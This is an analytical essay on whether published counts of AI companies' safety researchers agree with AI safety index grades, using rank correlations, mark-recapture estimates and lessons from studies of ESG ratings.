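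Because of publication delays, author lists undercount a growing team and overcount a shrinking one. A researcher who joins in January may have no paper from the new employer until the autumn, and one who leaves in January may appear on its papers until then. A sudden loss of staff therefore shows up late and gradually, over many months. People who do unpublished work, probably including nearly everyone who investigates misuse, never appear.

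### Twelve authors a year later

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from December 2023, shows how quickly an author list goes out of date. For this paper, the Superalignment team's best known, researchers trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one to study how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its 12 authors are Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Wu.

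At least seven of the 12 had left OpenAI a year later. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024, The Information reported. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. In August, Goldman named Burns, Kirchner and Wu among those who had left. The other five don't appear in these reports, which is fairly good evidence that they stayed, but not proof, because journalists are less likely to notice when a less prominent researcher leaves.

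Seven out of 12 is 58%, somewhat more than the 47% in Kokotajlo's estimate of 14 departures from a group of 30. Twelve people picked at random from a group of 30 that later lost 14 would include seven or more of the leavers about a quarter of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. The authors were not a random sample, though. They included both leaders of the team, and people with famous papers get more offers from rivals. The two figures also partly describe the same departures. But anyone can check the names on the author list, and Kokotajlo's starting figure of 30 has never come with a list of names.

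Someone who used the paper in December 2024 to list OpenAI's safety researchers would have included seven people who had left and missed most of the people who did work there. Four of the authors had left by the time OpenAI disbanded the team that May, so at most eight of the roughly 25 people it reassigned can have been authors. A count would need many papers to find the rest, and a current profile or website for each author to check who had stayed.

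### Why papers are not people

Several studies count a company's safety papers without counting their authors. The literature review that the Future of Life Institute used in its first edition, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), found 80 relevant papers from three companies in about two and a half years. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. Their count is higher partly because they covered five companies and six universities over a longer period, and partly because they used a much broader definition of what to include.

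A more recent study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), estimated the share of companies' published research that was about safety. Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, then used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke also fitted a curve to show how the share of safety items had changed at each company.

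The safety share of Anthropic's posts had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly. These results didn't match the common belief, which Finke describes, that Anthropic puts the most into safety and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are tied behind it. Finke suggests that someone who looked only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The three companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the study is too imprecise to establish a new ranking. The mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about headcounts that end in an intuitive guess, because a person who already believes that Anthropic cares most about safety may guess a higher number for Anthropic.

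Readers found two serious faults. The first is that Finke's program had not searched the separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts much of its safety work. One reader listed 15 missing items, which Finke agreed to add in a second version. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that developers publish safety research fairly freely but rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

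This can badly distort a share. A hypothetical company has 100 researchers, ten of them on safety, and each produces one paper a year. The company publishes all ten safety papers and only ten of the other 90, so safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research staff. The next year, to promote its products, it publishes 40 of the other papers. The safety share of its publications drops from 50% to 20%, although every researcher still has the same job. Finke thought that something like this might explain the trend at Anthropic, where the people who build products such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal.

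Counting safety papers avoids the denominator problem, but converting the count into people is no easier. Dividing the paper counts on the Future of Life Institute's list (28 for OpenAI, 46 for Anthropic) by McAleese's headcounts gives 1.9 papers per person at OpenAI and 1.2 at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers may have been more productive, the company may have had more of them than McAleese thought, or its papers may include work by people who had left before he counted. These numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The paper counts and headcounts rank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in the same order, but McAleese looked at what each company had published when he guessed the headcounts, so the two rankings aren't fully independent.

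Finke recognised that the study's biggest weakness was treating every publication as equal, and suggested weighting papers by their number of authors. That would help, but a paper with 40 authors seldom contains 40 times the work. Finke also called the Future of Life Institute's index a much better version of the same exercise, so anyone trying to test the index will need other evidence.

### Combining two incomplete lists

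Profiles and author lists each miss people, but an outsider who has both can estimate how many people appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that a profile search finds 60 safety staff at a company and a search of papers finds 50 authors who still work there, with 30 people on both lists. The two lists contain 80 different people, so there are at least 80 safety staff. Of the 50 authors, 30 also turned up in the profile search, which suggests that the search finds about 60% of safety staff. If 60 people are 60% of the total, the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

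60 × 50 / 30 = 100

By this estimate, about 20 people are on neither list. With numbers of this size, the true total would be between about 85 and 115 if chance were the only source of error. That would be precise enough to distinguish a company with 100 safety staff from one with 40.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, which is probably false for safety researchers. Someone who enjoys publicity will publish papers and keep a detailed profile, while someone who works on confidential tests may do neither. The lists then overlap more than the formula assumes, which makes the profile search look more thorough than it is and the estimate too low.

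Suppose a company has 200 safety staff. Half are outgoing, and each of them has a 50% chance of appearing in the profile search and a 40% chance of appearing in the author search. The other half are private, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in each search. On average, the profile search will find 60 people and the author search 50, as before, but only 21 people will be on both lists. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 21, or about 143, which is 57 too low.

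The estimate misses safety staff who had no chance of appearing on either list, and the lists may give no sign of the error. If the company in the first example had another 60 safety staff who never published and had no profiles, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 160. The estimate is therefore best read as the number of safety staff who had some chance of being found. A company that discourages employees from publishing or describing their work online will seem to have a smaller safety team than it does.

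Mistakes in the lists usually raise the estimate instead. If the counter misses five of the 30 matches, perhaps because Jeff is Jeffrey on one list, the overlap drops to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. Including authors who have left also raises it. If ten of the 50 authors no longer work at the company, and the profile search has correctly left them out, the estimate should be 60 × 40 / 30, or 80, instead of 100. For a team like Superalignment, where more than half of one paper's authors had left within a year, a counter who didn't check for departures could overestimate the staff by a factor of two.

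The method is more reliable when safety staff are defined narrowly. Under a broad definition, the profile list will include many people who fight misuse and never write papers, while the author list will be mostly researchers. Few names will appear on both lists because the two searches find different professions, and the formula will then overestimate the total by hundreds. The counter can avoid this by estimating the staff for each kind of work separately, and by using the formula only where people could plausibly have appeared on both lists. Misuse staff hardly publish at all, so they can be counted only from profiles, with the limits of that method.

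## Do the grades agree with the headcounts?

Grades and headcounts agree closely when the count includes only technical safety researchers and the grades come from the same few months. In summer 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI ranked in the same order on safety staff, on the Future of Life Institute's existential safety score and on AI Lab Watch's score for safety research. But several reasonable changes to the count weaken the match, and rankings that involve no staff numbers fit the grades about as well.

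Mentat connects the two kinds of evidence, calling the staffing picture "the quiet companion to that report card", meaning the institute's existential safety grades. Headcounts and grades are both low, but that doesn't show whether companies with more safety staff get better grades. Finding out requires comparing companies with each other.

The table below lists each headcount beside the grades closest to it in date. The first four headcounts are McAleese's estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and xAI and Z.ai reported their own. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and AI Lab Watch (2025).

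| Company | Technical safety staff | Existential Safety, July 2025 | Overall, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch safety research, July 2025 | Existential Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 (September 2025) | 1.00 | 2.64 | 68% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 30 (September 2025) | 0.77 | 1.76 | 56% | D |
| OpenAI | 15 (September 2025) | 0.67 | 2.10 | 37% | D+ |
| Meta | 5 (September 2025) | 0.33 | 1.06 | 28% | F |
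| xAI | 4 (July 2025) | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0% | F |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | 20–30 (December 2025) | 0 | 0.62 | Not rated | F |

Nobody seems to have published a count for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

### By number of staff

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

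where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For the four companies that McAleese counted, every d is zero on existential safety and on AI Lab Watch's score, so both correlations are 1. On the overall score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind change places. Each is then one rank out, Σd² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Four companies are too few to rule out luck, even if the grades and headcounts rank them in the same order. There are 24 possible orders, of which one matches the headcount order exactly and one reverses it. The probability of getting one of these two orders by chance is 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

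The next table shows how the result changes under other choices that a careful person might make.

| Comparison of staff with grades | Companies | Spearman correlation | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety, July 2025 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Overall score, July 2025, instead | 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Existential Safety letters, July 2026, instead | 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Existential Safety, July 2025, with Google DeepMind's staff above Anthropic's | 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
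| The same grades and original counts, plus xAI | 5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Plus xAI, with three staff at Meta instead of five | 5 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Plus xAI and Z.ai | 6 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The fourth row takes into account a reader's claim to McAleese that Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety staff. If Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind would rank first. But McAleese thought he might have undercounted Anthropic too, so the original order may still be right.

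Adding xAI gives the only p-value below 5%, because five companies can be ranked in 120 ways and 2/120 is 0.017. That result depends on Meta having more safety staff than xAI. McAleese's figure of five for Meta was a guess, and xAI reported four. If Meta had three, the p-value would go back to 0.083.

Z.ai weakens the agreement between grades and headcounts the most. If we count its staff as 25, the middle of its range, it would rank third on staff, ahead of OpenAI, and last on existential safety. There is a good case for leaving it out, because its figure includes a post-training team. There is also a case for leaving out xAI, whose four people all spent at least some of their time on product safety. The result is statistically significant with xAI included and Z.ai left out, but not with both included.

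### By share of staff

Calculating the share of staff who work on safety requires each company's total headcount. Olson put Anthropic at roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026. In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, she put OpenAI at about twice that, or about 4,000. Her later total of just over 11,000 for four companies leaves roughly 5,000 for Google DeepMind and xAI together.

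With McAleese's counts, safety researchers would be 2% of staff at Anthropic, at least 0.6% at Google DeepMind and just under 0.4% at OpenAI, the same ranking as before. The staff totals are about five months newer than the counts, but this is unlikely to affect Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic would need more than 10,600 employees for its 40 researchers to be as small a share of staff as OpenAI's 15.

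Google DeepMind's place is less certain because it is part of a much larger company. Its 30 researchers are 0.016% of the 183,000 employees Olson gives for Google, a share far below OpenAI's. DeepMind's own staff is the more natural denominator for a count of DeepMind researchers, but using it makes a parent company look better if it keeps its safety researchers in one small unit. The same problem applies to McAleese's count of five people at Meta, who belong to a new group within a huge company.

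A small company can also employ hardly any safety staff and still have them make up a respectable share of its workforce. If xAI had about 1,070 employees in the summer of 2025, its four safety staff would have been the same share of its workforce as OpenAI's 15 were of OpenAI's. OpenAI's existential safety score was nearly three times xAI's, so on that assumption the score would fit the number of safety staff much better than the share.

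But only three companies have usable shares, and they can be ranked in only six ways. Even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33, so the shares add almost no statistical evidence.

### Under a broader definition

Adding McAleese's governance staff brings Google DeepMind to 40 and OpenAI to 25. Anthropic stays at 40 only because he listed none of its policy staff, and adding one would put it back in the lead. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that the lists included Google DeepMind but left out the safety and governance teams of other frontier companies, and wanted all of them included or none. McAleese agreed to add more. He also said he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and that some guesses might be too high.

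A broader count of safety staff could move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. If Mentat's figure of about 200 for OpenAI is part of Olson's total of 373, OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Those 200 people would be 5% of its workforce, and Anthropic would need more than 100 safety staff to have a larger share. Anthropic ranks first on both the institute's overall score and AI Lab Watch.

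The ranking by safety share could also change within months. Mentat notes a report, published three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If it did so without hiring any safety staff, its safety share would fall from 5% to a little over 2.5%.

| Ranking | Narrow count, by number | Narrow count, by share | Broad count, if OpenAI has 200 of the 373 |
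|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic above OpenAI | Holds, 40 to 15 | Holds, 2% to 0.4% | Reverses by number; uncertain by share |
| Google DeepMind above OpenAI | Holds, 30 to 15 | Holds, unless the denominator is all of Google | Reverses by number; probably by share |
| Anthropic above Google DeepMind | Holds on McAleese's figures; one reader's correction could reverse it | Holds | Unknown |
| OpenAI above Meta | Holds, 15 to 5 | Unknown | Unknown |
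| OpenAI above xAI | Holds, 15 to 4 | Uncertain | Holds |

OpenAI's lead over xAI in the number of safety staff is the only result here that holds under both definitions, and it may not hold if safety staff are measured as a share of all employees. Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost certainly have more safety staff than xAI under any definition, although nobody has published a broad count for either. Meta is harder to place because it runs some of the world's largest social networks, so it might well rank first in a count that included everyone who deals with misuse.

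The published grades disagree on whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI ranks higher. Google DeepMind was ahead on existential safety in July 2025 and on AI Lab Watch, while OpenAI was ahead on the institute's overall score and, a year later, on existential safety. A new headcount would therefore match at least one of these grades, whichever company it put first.

### How much the ties hide

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave two companies a D+ for existential safety, one a D and six an F. These ties would keep the correlation below 1 even if the panel's grades followed headcount perfectly.

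To see why, suppose that all nine companies had different numbers of safety staff and that the grades never contradicted that order. The headcount ranks would run from 1 to 9. On the grades, the two companies with a D+ share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The company with a D gets 3. The six companies with an F share ranks 4 to 9, so each gets 6.5. The average rank is 5 on both measures, and the squared distances from it add up to

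- 60 for the headcount: 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16
- 42 for the grades: 2 × 3.5² + 2² + 6 × 1.5²

Multiplying each company's two distances and adding the results also gives 42, because each tied rank is the average of the headcount ranks it replaces. The highest possible Spearman correlation is therefore

42 / √(60 × 42) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84

Kendall's tau-b, another measure of agreement, compares companies two at a time. Nine companies make 36 pairs. The six F's account for 15 tied pairs and the two D+'s for one more, which leaves 20 pairs that the grades can put in order. If all 20 agree with the headcount, tau-b is

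20 / √(36 × 20) ≈ 0.75

So a correlation of 0.7 with these grades would be closer to full agreement than it sounds. We would also learn very little from full agreement, because the ties mean that any of 1,440 different headcount orders would give the same 0.84. Mistral could have 100 safety researchers and Meta only one, as long as the top three companies had more than Mistral.

Numerical scores can break ties like these. In July 2025, the five companies in the first table other than Z.ai got a D, a D- and three F's. The correlation between their grades and staff is 0.89 using letters alone and 1 using the institute's numerical scores. But Meta and xAI were only 0.10 points apart, and on a panel of six, one reviewer giving a D- instead of an F would move a score by 0.12. The order of those two companies may therefore depend on one reviewer's judgment. For July 2026, the institute published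 only letter grades for each domain.

The shortage of headcounts is a bigger problem than the ties. With counts for all nine companies, a perfect match with the July 2026 letters would be quite strong evidence that the match wasn't luck. The letters can be assigned to the nine companies in 252 ways, and only two of those would give a correlation of 0.84 or −0.84, so the p-value would be 0.008.

### Where the two disagree

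Z.ai and xAI both got an F for existential safety in 2026. Z.ai reported "10+" technical safety staff that year, while xAI had reported four a year earlier and may have had none by the time it was graded. If resourcing affected the grade much, Z.ai should be somewhat ahead. Z.ai may have scored higher, but an F covers every average from zero to just under 0.7, so no one outside the institute would know.

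In July 2025, xAI scored 0.23 with four safety staff, while Zhipu (now Z.ai) scored zero with a larger team. The panel could hardly have given Zhipu credit for its team, because the company had treated the staffing question as confidential. The panel might also have been right to exclude the whole team from a grade for preparing against extreme risks, because Z.ai described its safety centre's mission as immediate product safety.

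Z.ai did get credit for its staff in a different domain, safety frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no safety frameworks of their own, and all three signed the same Chinese industry commitments. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which reviewers credited for their safety teams, got a D- in this domain, while DeepSeek got an F. This is the clearest case of safety staff affecting a grade, and a comparison that used only existential safety would miss it. The credit was simply for having a team, since Alibaba Cloud got the same D- as Z.ai without returning the survey or giving any number.

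On AI Lab Watch, Meta scored 28 percentage points higher than xAI for safety research, although their safety staffs differed by only about one person. Google DeepMind and OpenAI differed by 15 safety staff but only 19 points. DeepSeek scored 8% with no known safety team, while xAI scored 0% with four safety staff. Meta and DeepSeek release model weights, and Meta publishes safety papers. Both practices can earn points in this category, so the score probably reflects what the companies released more than whom they employed.

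By McAleese's count, Google DeepMind had twice as many safety researchers as OpenAI, but OpenAI's overall score was 0.34 points higher in July 2025 and 0.27 higher a year later. One explanation is that governance and information sharing make up a third of the overall score. OpenAI gets credit there for publishing its whistleblowing policy, which is unrelated to the size of its research staff. McAleese's count of 15 for OpenAI could also be too low.

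### Why paper counts cannot be the check

A reader who distrusts the headcounts could compare the grades with the number of safety papers instead. For the nine companies in the July 2026 edition, that number has a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the existential safety grade. But the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the same paper counts as evidence for one of the domain's four indicators, so the grades may match the counts because the reviewers relied on them.

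This is criterion contamination, and it can produce agreement even when the grades are badly wrong about safety resources. Suppose that Wren's 30 safety staff publish ten papers a year, while Larch's 120 do mostly confidential testing and publish two. A panel that judges by papers will rank Wren first, and so will anyone who checks the panel by counting papers, even though Larch has four times as many people working on safety.

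Collecting the papers again from scratch might correct mistakes in the first list, but the new list would still measure publication, which the indicator already rewards. Paper counts can show whether reviewers paid attention to published research, but not whether published research is a good guide to staff, computing power or money.

The same problem affects McAleese's headcounts to some degree, since he guessed them partly from published work. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which asks whether staff still predict grades among companies with similar numbers of papers. Here it fails completely. From 2023 to 2025 the institute lists 38 safety papers for Anthropic, 33 for Google DeepMind, 23 for OpenAI, six for Meta and none for xAI. That is the same order as the staff counts and the July 2025 existential safety scores, so all three correlations are 1, and the formula gives

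(1 − 1 × 1) / √((1 − 1²)(1 − 1²)) = 0/0

Only companies that rank differently on safety staff and on papers could help us tell the two explanations apart. Z.ai is the best available example, with at least ten safety staff and no papers on the list. We would expect its F if the panel went by papers, but also if the panel cared only about research on extreme risks.

### Openness, reputation and size

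A company that describes its safety work in public is easier to grade, and its safety staff are easier to count. It might therefore score higher on both measures than a secretive rival that puts just as much into safety. The institute's grades for information sharing allow a rough check. In July 2026 they had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with its existential safety grades, and the two sets of grades never put two companies in opposite orders. A headcount with no ties could not have had a higher correlation with the existential safety grades, even if it ranked the companies in a fully consistent order.

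That doesn't prove that openness caused the existential safety grades. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more open, and the same panel gave both sets of grades, so a reviewer's general opinion of a company could have affected both. But in that edition, no other company beat Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in any of the six domains, so a headcount that put those three on top would agree with nearly everything the panel graded.

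If the grades tracked research staff in particular, headcount should correlate more strongly with grades for existential safety than with those for current harms, which rest largely on benchmarks and product safeguards. Without Z.ai, the correlation between staff and the July 2025 grades was 1 for existential safety, 0.9 for risk assessment and 0.67 for current harms. Including Z.ai lowers these to 0.66, 0.64 and 0.35, but current harms still has the weakest correlation. This expected pattern is probably the best evidence in these figures that the grades reflect something more specific than a good reputation. It is fragile, though, because it depends on OpenAI's first place on current harms. If OpenAI had come third, the current harms correlation without Z.ai would have been 0.97.

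Reputation alone fits the grades very well. According to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke's social circle takes for granted a ranking that places Mistral, Meta and xAI level with each other below Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba last. The full ranking correlates at 0.85 with the July 2026 existential safety grades, and again no two companies appear in opposite orders. Finke's circle may be well informed, but it may also have picked up the ranking from the index itself. McAleese could have absorbed the same opinions before he made his guesses.

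Company size explains much less. Microsoft had 228,000 employees by Olson's account, more than 100 times as many as Anthropic, yet AI Lab Watch gave it 15% for safety research and Anthropic 68%. OpenAI, with twice Anthropic's workforce, also scored lower than Anthropic. Size might still matter at the bottom of the ranking. A developer with a few hundred employees may have nobody to spare to run a research fellowship, document its tests or answer a 35-question survey. It could then get an F even if a larger share of its staff worked on safety than at Google DeepMind.

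## How have other ratings of companies fared when checked against outcomes?

Safety indices grade so few companies that even a perfect match with headcounts could be luck. Researchers have much more data on ratings of ordinary companies. Since the 1980s, investors have used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which cover matters such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. Several careful checks against independent records found these ratings less informative than the raters implied in their marketing, although ratings of past harm did fairly well.

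### Ratings and pollution records

KLD, an American rating firm, gave companies up to seven environmental "strengths", such as a strong programme to prevent pollution, and up to seven "concerns", such as substantial recent fines. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared KLD's ratings of 588 American companies from 1991 to 2003 with official records of their toxic emissions, penalties for breaking environmental law, and major spills.

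KLD was better at identifying companies with high total emissions than companies with high emissions relative to sales. It had recorded a concern for substantial emissions at 81% of the 31 companies in the top 3% for total emissions, but at only 53% of the 32 companies in the top 3% for emissions relative to sales. Safety panels could have the same weakness, since a team of 40 researchers is easy to see whether the company employs 400 people or 40,000.

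Chatterji and colleagues tested whether KLD's ratings predicted outcomes that KLD had not already seen. Emissions data took about two years to become public, so they compared each rating with emissions from the same year. For penalties and spills, they used records from two years after the rating. They controlled for industry and company size, and then also for the company's own earlier record.

| Outcome | Difference with one extra concern | Difference after allowing for the company's earlier record |
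|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year (average 1.06) | 0.17 more | 0.09 more |
| Chance of a major spill | 19% higher | 15% higher |

Strengths had no clear relationship with any of these outcomes. Companies with the strength for pollution prevention had somewhat lower emissions and penalties, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. KLD may have misjudged the programmes, or it may have judged them correctly and the programmes did little to reduce pollution. Chatterji and colleagues point out that they tested only harms, so strengths might still predict successes such as greener products.

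Even the concerns added little for anyone who already had the pollution records. A model using a company's industry, size and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in its later emissions. A model using KLD's ratings instead of past emissions explained 74.5%, and one using both explained 83.2%. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that KLD was making poor use of public data. They advised it to give past outcomes more weight and to stop reducing detailed figures to a yes or no.

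Other KLD ratings have done better. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that KLD's diversity and governance ratings measured past performance and predicted future performance. Past performance didn't fully explain why the ratings predicted future performance. These ratings may have done better because outsiders can see who sits on a company's board more easily than they can judge how it runs a factory.

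Past harm also predicts some outcomes better than others. *Managing corporate controversies*, by the asset manager Schroders, found no meaningful relationship between the number of controversies a company had faced and its chance of facing another. A factory that pollutes this year will probably pollute next year, but scandals are rarer and less regular. Safety staffing is probably more like pollution in this respect, because most teams keep most of their people from one year to the next, though OpenAI's Superalignment team did not.

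### Letter grades for governance

After Enron collapsed in 2001, several firms did good business selling ratings of how well companies were governed. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) checked four of these ratings, as they stood at the end of 2005, against later restatements (corrections to published accounts), shareholder class-action lawsuits, profits, company value and share returns.

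| Rating firm | How it produced the rating | Companies rated | Did better ratings go with fewer restatements? | Did better ratings go with fewer lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | Statistical analysis, mainly of accounts | 6,714 | Yes | Yes |
| Institutional Shareholder Services | Statistical model with 64 variables | 5,059 | No | No |
| GovernanceMetrics International | Hundreds of yes-or-no items, weighted | 1,565 | Yes | Only after allowing for other factors |
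| The Corporate Library | Analysts' judgment, from A to F | 1,906 | No | Only before allowing for other factors |

The Corporate Library's method was the most like a safety index's, because its analysts graded companies on their own judgment instead of using checklists. The firm advertised that it had identified the boards of Enron and WorldCom as likely to run into trouble well before those companies failed. In the test, its overall grade didn't predict restatements, but its separate score for accounting concerns did. That is a reason to compare safety staffing with the existential safety grade as well as the overall grade. But a narrower score isn't always better, since the audit score from Institutional Shareholder Services didn't predict restatements.

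A rating can be a statistically significant predictor and still be of little practical use. Daines and colleagues tried to identify the 108 companies that restated their accounts among 1,489 that GovernanceMetrics had rated. Using only financial information, their model flagged 98 companies, 11 of them correctly. Adding the rating raised the number correctly flagged to 28, but false alarms rose from 87 to 212. The share of flagged companies that restated their accounts was about 11% without the rating and 12% with it, so the rating mostly made the model flag more companies. An investor who badly wanted to avoid restatements might still accept the extra false alarms.

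The later journal version of *Rating the Ratings* concluded that such rankings do not give shareholders useful information. Daines and colleagues suggested that some customers had bought them for the underlying data, and others for protection against accusations of careless investing. A rating's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is valid, and so is press coverage of a safety index.

Most pairs of the four ratings were also nearly uncorrelated. The GovernanceMetrics and Institutional Shareholder Services ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but the correlations for the other five pairs were between about −0.01 and 0.08. The firms were either measuring different things under the name of governance or measuring the same thing badly.

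### Why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 scores that six major ESG raters gave 924 companies. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in the top 10% for one rater could be below average for another. Credit ratings from different agencies, which all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

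The researchers sorted all 709 indicators behind the scores into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. They then estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

- *Measurement*, 56%: raters use different evidence for the same thing. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases.
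- *Scope*, 38%: one rater covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- *Weighting*, 6%: raters differ on how much each subject should count.

These shares depend partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. But they got consistent results with categories from an outside standards body, and very similar ones with data from 2017.

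Whether to count AI developers' papers, staff or money is a question of measurement. If safety indices resemble ESG ratings, agreeing on what to count would bring their grades closer together than agreeing on weights would. Weights could matter more on the Future of Life Institute's panel, though, because each reviewer chooses their own.

Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, often called a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, even after the researchers accounted for differences between companies and between categories. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A similar effect could help explain why the same three companies lead the institute's index in every domain. Berg and colleagues could separate the effect from real differences between companies because they had several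 raters' scores for the same companies and categories. The institute publishes only its panel's combined grades, so readers can't do the same for its index.

Even if weighting causes little disagreement between raters, it can change a company's score when the company's conduct hasn't changed. Cornaggia found in *ESG Ratings Management* that the part of a company's score that came from the rater's weights did not predict damaging incidents in the following year. Score changes that come from the Future of Life Institute's revisions to its indicators could also fail to predict such incidents.

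### Before or after the scandal

A rating is most useful to investors if it falls before a scandal becomes public. *Corporate scandals and the reliability of ESG assessments* (Utz, 2019) compares companies' scores from the rating agency Asset4 before, during and after 67 scandals from 2004 to 2014. Scores for past conduct fell when the scandal broke and later recovered to slightly below their old level. The overall scores, which combine past conduct with policies and plans, did not help predict scandals. Utz also cites Volkswagen, whose place in a leading sustainability index was confirmed days before its emissions scandal became public in September 2015. The company was removed from the index immediately afterwards.

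Scores for policies and plans rose slightly during the scandals, perhaps because companies in trouble often announce reforms, such as a new compliance officer or more independent directors. OpenAI likewise set up a Safety and Security Committee within weeks of the May 2024 resignations. A safety grade based largely on plans could therefore rise just after a company has lost many of its researchers.

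Larger studies disagree about whether ESG scores can predict scandals. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that companies with higher scores were less likely to have one. Their data covered more than 13,000 events in 86 countries, according to AlphaGalileo's *ESG and Scandal Risk*. But Board Agenda reported that Christina Kjaer and Tom Kirchmaier had found that a high social score in one year was strongly correlated with a scandal in the next. The scores may help predict scandals slightly, but too little to show up in 67 cases. The result may also depend on which scores and scandals a researcher chooses.

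Mirova's *Do high ESG scores actually reduce greenwashing risk?* summarizes research on 417 accusations that large European companies had exaggerated their environmental virtues. Large companies with high ESG scores faced the most accusations. Some of these accusations may have been justified, but large companies with good reputations also attract more scrutiny.

### Scores that changed after publication

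Anyone testing old ratings needs the scores that people could see at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, downloaded Refinitiv's ESG scores for 2011 to 2017 twice, in September 2018 and September 2020. The two downloads should have matched, but the median overall score was 18% lower in the second and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the companies in the top tenth of one version were also in the top tenth of the other.

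In April 2020, Refinitiv announced a new scoring method, which it also applied to past years. Companies had previously received half marks when they didn't answer certain yes-or-no questions, but under the new method they received no marks. A company's 2012 score could therefore fall in 2020 because of information it hadn't disclosed eight years earlier.

The revision also changed the apparent relationship between the scores and later share returns. In the original data, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not have better returns afterwards. In the revised data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned this extra return by following the scores, because the revised scores did not exist at the time.

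Refinitiv continued to make smaller changes without announcing them. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared downloads from February and March 2021, six weeks apart, and found that 86% of the past scores had changed, though only 6% of companies had any change in the raw data. The researchers argue that Refinitiv had a commercial reason to strengthen the link between its scores and returns. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected their allegations, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. Whatever the motive, the revised scores are unsuitable for testing what the original ones predicted. In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling access to its scores as they had stood on past dates. Utz's scores came from Asset4, an earlier name for the same database, so repeating his study with a fresh download might give a different result.

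The Future of Life Institute publishes each edition as a separate report, which preserves the original grades. AI Lab Watch does not publish separate editions, and its 2024 scores for OpenAI are missing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The studies of ordinary companies could detect much weaker relationships than any study of AI developers can, because they covered many more companies. In a simple comparison of 924 companies, a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with nine companies the correlation must be about 0.67. Even the average correlation between two ESG raters, 0.54, would not be significant in a sample of nine.

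The researchers also had better data to check the ratings against, because the data didn't depend on a company's willingness to answer a survey. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to a government agency, and listed companies disclose restatements in official filings. The emissions data cover only facilities in the United States, though, so a company could look cleaner by moving its dirtiest work abroad.

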